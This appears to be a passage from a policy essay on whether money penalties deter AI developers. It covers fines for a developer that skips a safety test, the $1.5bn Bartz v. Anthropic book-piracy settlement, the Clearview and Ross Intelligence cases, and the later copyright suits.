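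Penalties under American pollution law can take account of what a violator saved. The Clean Water Act directs judges to consider the economic benefit of a violation. Since 1984 the Environmental Protection Agency's general policy has been to recover that benefit and add a sum for the seriousness of the violation. An AI regulator could estimate the savings from skipped tests in much the same way as savings from missing pollution controls, but the profit from launching early would be much harder to estimate.

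### When the danger is far larger than the saving

Now suppose the skipped test costs only $2m, and that without it there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model will help cause a $50bn disaster. The average harm from skipping the test is $50m, 25 times the saving.

Taking the $2m would deter the developer only if it was certain to be caught. If a court took it only after a disaster, the developer would expect to pay $2,000. Damages would work if the developer could pay them, because it would expect to owe $50m. But a company cannot lose more than its assets, so companies with fewer assets have less reason to run the test. A company with $5bn would expect to lose $5m, which is still enough to make it run the test, but a company with $1bn would expect to lose $1m, which is not.

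A fine of $50m for skipping the test, whether or not a disaster followed, would deter any developer that could pay it and had at least a 4% chance of being caught. Polinsky and Shavell's reasoning would support this amount because it is based on harm, although the regulator would charge for the risk without waiting for the loss. SB 53 is meant to prevent events that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1bn of damage, yet its maximum penalty of $1m is half the cost of the test in this example.

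To set such a fine, a regulator must estimate the danger, and a developer that skipped the test has avoided producing the best evidence of it. If the regulator resolved the resulting doubt in the developer's favour, the developer would pay less because it skipped the test. Courts already resolve doubts about the amount of profit against conscious wrongdoers, and a regulator could do the same with doubts about risk.

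## How AI developers responded to being made to pay

If having to pay deters developers, they should change how they obtain data after a large payment. The obvious case to examine is *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5bn to the owners of books it had downloaded from pirate sites. AP (2026) quotes the authors' lawyer, Justin Nelson, calling the settlement the largest known copyright recovery in history.

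### Pirated books and bought books

In June 2021 Anthropic co-founder Benjamin Mann used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system, to copy at least five million books from the pirate site Library Genesis. In July 2022 the company took at least two million more from a similar site, Pirate Library Mirror. Sony Music Publishing's *Complaint* (2026), from a later suit, gives these dates.

In 2024 Anthropic began buying books as well. *重生之我在Anthropic 做耗材* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports that the company spent tens of millions of dollars on millions of second-hand copies, cut off their spines and fed the pages through high-speed scanners. Anthropic keeps the scans in a permanent research library and has chosen only a small part of them for training.

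The novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic in 2024. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled partly in their favor. He held that training a model on books was fair use, because the model uses them for a very different purpose from the original. Scanning a bought book was also fair use, since Anthropic destroyed the paper copy and so still had only one. But he refused to treat the pirated copies as fair use, which Anthropic had kept whether or not it trained on them. Buying a book later did not remove liability for pirating it, though it might reduce the statutory damages.

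The case now depended on how Anthropic had obtained the books. Alsup let the authors sue on behalf of other copyright owners, and Anthropic asked an appeal court to reverse that decision. The two sides announced a settlement on 26 August 2025, as the deadline for gathering evidence approached, according to their joint *Bartz v Anthropic Case Management Statement* (2026).

### The terms

Anthropic's settlement covers 482,460 books. It had downloaded seven million copies, but many were duplicates, and the class excluded any book whose owner had not registered the copyright early enough to claim statutory damages. Anthropic pays about $3,000 for each book covered.

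Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over when Alsup retired, gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. In her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), she noted that $3,000 a book was four times the usual statutory minimum of $750, and that owners had claimed 91.3% of the books. She cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.6m. That left $3,127 for each claimed book, according to a calculation in Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

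The *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2025) let Anthropic spread the payments over two years, at an interest rate close to the US government's own, but required it to pay sooner if it raised a large sum from investors. Anthropic's stock-market flotation in November 2026 raised $81.3bn, which made the last $450m due within 30 days. Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026) reports that the first payments, about $2,204 a book, were due to go out in the week of 23 November.

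Anthropic also had to destroy the pirated files and every copy made from them within 30 days of the final judgment, except any the law required it to preserve. It could keep its scans. Some owners asked the judge to order the deletion of models or create a licensing scheme, but she ruled that these requests went beyond the settlement. The owners gave up their claims over downloading, scanning and training up to 25 August 2025, but kept any claims over Claude's output and later conduct. Anthropic received no licence to use the books in future.

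AP reported that Anthropic had used the pirated copies to train Claude. But Anthropic stated in the agreement that no part of either pirated collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. If that is true, disgorgement would probably have produced very little, because the owners would have had to connect Anthropic's revenue with files that were not used to train its commercial models. They could still have argued that Anthropic saved the price of the books, or that research on them helped it build later models. Statutory damages required no such link, which is a large part of why the owners had so much bargaining power.

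### A small sum or a large one

Some owners objected that $1.5bn was too little. The class could have won $72.4bn at the statutory maximum of $150,000 a book. Martínez-Olguín answered that the owners might have lost at trial, and that an award of many billions might not have survived a constitutional challenge.

The settlement also looks smaller over time because Anthropic has grown quickly. In September 2025, the company said that investors had valued it at $183bn and that its annualised revenue had passed $5bn. By mid-2026 its valuation was $965bn, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO*, and its annualised revenue was more than $47bn, according to AI Musicpreneur (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that it had $131bn on hand when it filed to go public.

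| Compared with | Amount | The $1.5bn as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Statutory maximum for the listed books | $72.4bn | 2% |
| Annualised revenue, August 2025 | $5bn | 30% |
| Valuation, September 2025 | $183bn | 0.8% |
| Annualised revenue, mid-2026 | $47bn | 3% |
| Valuation, mid-2026 | $965bn | 0.2% |
| Money on hand, October 2026 | $131bn | 1% |

Sony and the other music publishers suing Anthropic argue that the company regards its $1.5bn copyright settlement as "just the cost of doing business", and compare the sum with a valuation of $2tn. The Authors Guild, which represents writers, argues instead in *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026) that industrial-scale piracy now has a "hefty price tag".

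A developer choosing how to obtain books would compare a possible payment with the money piracy saves, and has little reason to compare it with the company's total value. Deven Desai, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, told Bloomberg Government that Anthropic "should've just bought them" and put the average price of a book at about $20 (*Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*). At that price, a copy of every book Anthropic downloaded would have cost about $140m before scanning. The settlement was nearly 11 times as much, so buying the books would be cheaper on average for a developer with more than about a 9% chance of having to pay a similar sum.

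This leaves out the time that piracy saved. According to Huxiu, Anthropic's method could handle between 500,000 and two million books in six months. At that rate, seven million books would have taken between 21 months and seven years, although more contractors would have sped up the work. For a company whose revenue grew about ninefold in a year, even a short head start could be worth more than $1.5bn if the books improved something it sold.

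The settlement looks less favourable to the authors when compared with licence fees. In November 2024 HarperCollins offered to license some of its non-fiction books to a developer, reportedly Microsoft, for $5,000 each for three years, split equally with the author. At that price, the books in the settlement would have cost $2.4bn. Anthropic paid less per book after its piracy came to light than another developer had agreed to pay in advance. However, HarperCollins was licensing a selection of titles, and the settlement gave Anthropic no right to future use.

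### Buying, licensing and disclosing

Anthropic changed its methods before it paid anyone, starting to buy books in 2024, more than a year before the settlement. PayAuthors' *Anthropic says it halted a 2022 training run* (2026) reports the company's claim that it stopped training a model in 2022 to remove the pirated books. Anthropic said this while defending itself against an author who had left the settlement, so it had an interest in saying so. Even if the claim is accurate, the company kept the pirated files until the settlement required it to destroy them. The prospect of a lawsuit may have made it careful about training, but was evidently not enough to make it give up the files.

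Other developers may be copying the scanning method. Huxiu reports that suppliers now offer to buy up to a million printed books at a time for unnamed AI clients. The clients want books printed before 2022, which contain no AI-generated text. Alsup's ruling explains this at least as well as the payment does, and also gives developers less reason to pay for a licence. *Authors wary of content ownership despite court ruling on Anthropic case* (Veltman, 2026) reports that authors remain uneasy about this part of the ruling.

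Licensing was growing well before the settlement, as these examples show.

| Date | Developer | Owner | Material |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Associated Press | News archive |
| February 2024 | Google | Reddit | Users' posts |
| May 2024 | OpenAI | News Corp | Newspaper articles |
| November 2024 | Reportedly Microsoft | HarperCollins | Non-fiction books |
| May 2025 | Amazon | New York Times | Articles and recipes |
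| *September 2025* | *Anthropic settlement filed* | | |
| October 2025 | Udio | Universal Music | Recordings and songs |
| November 2025 | Suno | Warner Music | Recordings and songs |
| December 2025 | Meta | CNN, Fox News, USA Today and others | News |

The two music deals came closest to the settlement, but each ended a lawsuit in which the record company was already seeking statutory damages. Under news agreements, developers often pay for current articles that a chatbot can show its users, which they cannot get by buying old books. Bloomberg Government noted in its report on the settlement that some of Anthropic's competitors had signed licences partly to avoid litigation, while Anthropic had announced none. The deals therefore support the view that the threat of lawsuits encourages licensing, but they don't show that Anthropic's payment added much to that threat.

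Rey Barceló, a Californian lawyer, writes in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's copyright settlement changed negotiations because it showed that a pirated library could threaten a company's existence. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, advised developers in *Anthropic's Landmark Copyright Settlement* (2025) to keep detailed records of where their data came from and to destroy infringing datasets promptly, though prompt destruction might also appeal to a developer trying to hide infringement. Nobody has published figures on how many developers followed the advice.

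There is little sign that Anthropic became more open. The public learned how it bought and scanned books mainly from documents that courts unsealed in the lawsuit, described in dpa-AFX's *Anthropic's AI Training Method Under Scrutiny* (2026). In its October 2026 filing for investors, the company wrote that courts had not settled how copyright applies to training, and defended its reliance on fair use, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Anthropic's IPO S1 defends fair use in acquiring & using training data* (2026). The filing barely mentions book scanning, according to Ayohata's *Anthropic上場申請書類 書籍スキャンについての言及はわずか* (2026), in a Japanese newsletter on publishing. Developers are publishing summaries of their training data, but the EU's AI Act and a Californian law in force since January 2026 require them to.

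### The suits of 2026

The clearest change after the settlement was in what owners did. They filed more lawsuits, mostly about copying that had happened years earlier.

The owners of 1,802 books left the settlement in time to sue separately. About 100 authors and publishers then did so, and Eagle Country's *Shakespeare v. Anthropic* reports that they are seeking up to $150,000 for each of nearly 500 works. If courts awarded the maximum for every excluded book, Anthropic would owe another $270m. The company admits downloading the pirated collections in 2021 and 2022, but in its answer to a lawsuit by another of these owners, it has asked the court to declare its copying of his book fair use.

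Music publishers first sued Anthropic over song lyrics in 2023. They filed a second suit in 2026 that focused on pirate sites, and Sony's suit followed in August. Sony alleges that Anthropic is still infringing, but the torrenting Sony describes dates from 2021 and 2022. The owners of 274 songs recorded by Elvis Presley are asking for nearly $50m, according to Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says*. That is close to $175,000 a song, which is the statutory maximum for wilful infringement plus the maximum for one removal of copyright information.

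Publishers also sued Meta in 2026 over books it allegedly pirated for its Llama models, first released in February 2023. Barceló describes a suit filed against Adobe in December 2025 over a ready-made dataset that allegedly contained pirated books. He advises companies to check where such datasets came from, even if anyone can download them for free.

None of these suits can show whether Anthropic's payment changed anyone's conduct, since the main copying they describe happened before the payment. The cases against xAI could be more useful. Two publishers and a group of authors allege that it trained its Grok models on pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it has released new versions of Grok since September 2025. If the plaintiffs obtain dated records of its training data, they may find out whether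 it used pirated books and, if so, whether it stopped after Anthropic paid.

The new suits affect future deterrence. The settlement raised the chance that a developer will have to pay, because it showed lawyers that a court would let book owners sue as a class and that the class could win substantial money. It also gave publishers a strong reason to register their copyrights promptly, so the next class will exclude fewer books.

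### A share of Clearview and nothing from Ross

Anthropic could afford to settle, but Clearview AI is a much smaller company. Clearview copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and built a search engine that lets the police identify people. Illinois law allows people to claim between $1,000 and $5,000 when a company collects their face data without consent, so the damages Clearview's victims might have won far exceeded the company's assets.

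The class suing Clearview AI agreed to take a stake in the company instead of an immediate payment. In March 2025 Judge Sharon Johnson Coleman, in Chicago, approved the settlement, which gave the class 23% of Clearview, worth about $52m at the company's valuation of $225m. The class receives cash if Clearview goes public or someone buys it. Alternatively, a court-appointed official can sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue up to September 2027.

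Because the settlement used a stake, the judge did not have to forecast Clearview's profits, and a company with no cash still gave something up. But the owners kept 77% of a business built on the photographs, and the victims now gain if it sells more searches. The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected that the settlement put no limits on what Clearview could do. The main limit on its business came from a 2022 settlement, which barred it from selling its database to most private companies in the United States and changed its conduct more than the payment did.

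Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine using summaries of court decisions from Westlaw, a database owned by Thomson Reuters. Thomson Reuters sued in 2020, and Ross closed in early 2021, blaming the cost of the case. It had nothing left to pay when a judge found in February 2025 that it had infringed the copyright in 2,243 of the summaries and that its copying was not fair use. The federal appeals court in Philadelphia also rejected fair use in September 2026. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the judges stressed that the case did not involve generative AI, but that lawyers expect copyright owners to cite it in generative AI cases almost immediately.

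Ross has closed, so Thomson Reuters cannot take its profits, and damages would be just as hard to collect. Legal bills put Ross out of business more than four years before any court decided that its copying was unlawful. Other start-ups may well have taken notice, but this kind of deterrent is poorly targeted, because Ross would have closed even if it had won.

### Founders and directors

Some copyright owners are now trying to make individuals pay. The 100 authors and publishers are suing Mann and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as well as the company, and Sony alleges that Amodei directed Mann to download the books. Founders have more reason to be careful if they might personally owe millions of dollars, unless the company has promised to pay for them.

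Shareholders are adding to the pressure through derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues a company's managers on its behalf and any money they pay goes to the company. Law360's *Apple Hit With Derivative Suit Over AI Copyright Infringement* reports that an Apple shareholder accuses its executives and directors of knowingly using copyrighted material to develop AI, although they knew that the owners might sue. Such suits partly answer Polinsky and Shavell's objection that punishing a company often hurts its shareholders instead of the employees responsible. But the shareholder will have to show that the managers harmed Apple. The managers may reply that the AI products were worth more to Apple than any damages it might pay, an argument that would be weaker if Apple had to give up its profits.

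### What else changed

The effect of Anthropic's payment is hard to separate from that of other events around the same time. Alsup ruled on fair use in June 2025. Two days later another California judge decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but warned that developers might lose if authors brought better evidence of harm to their market. Anthropic settled two months after that. A developer that switched from pirated to bought books in late 2025 could have been responding to Alsup's ruling, which would have made the switch sensible even if Anthropic had paid nothing. Licences were also becoming more common, and developers had far more money to spend on them.

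Other cases are just as hard to interpret. Google corrected the description of its tracking setting after the privacy verdict against it, but it may have done so to avoid further claims. Other companies deleted their models because FTC orders required it.

There is also no obvious comparison group, because every large American developer heard about the settlement at the same time. Chinese developers are less exposed to American courts, but they differ in too many other ways to serve as one.

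It may be better to compare registered and unregistered books, because Anthropic paid only for those registered in time for statutory damages. If the money is what deters developers, those training models after September 2025 should have become more careful with registered books than with unregistered ones. Alsup's ruling and public criticism apply equally to both. Outside researchers could test this with Jia and Nagaraj's missing-name test, comparing models released before and after the settlement on each kind of book. The books would need to be similarly popular, since well-known books are more likely to be registered.

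The test would miss one likely response. A developer worried about registered books might delete a whole pirated collection instead of sorting through it, and its models would then get worse at both registered and unregistered books. To detect this, researchers would need records of when developers downloaded, bought, licensed and deleted their data. The owners suing xAI and Meta can demand those records, though judges often keep them sealed.
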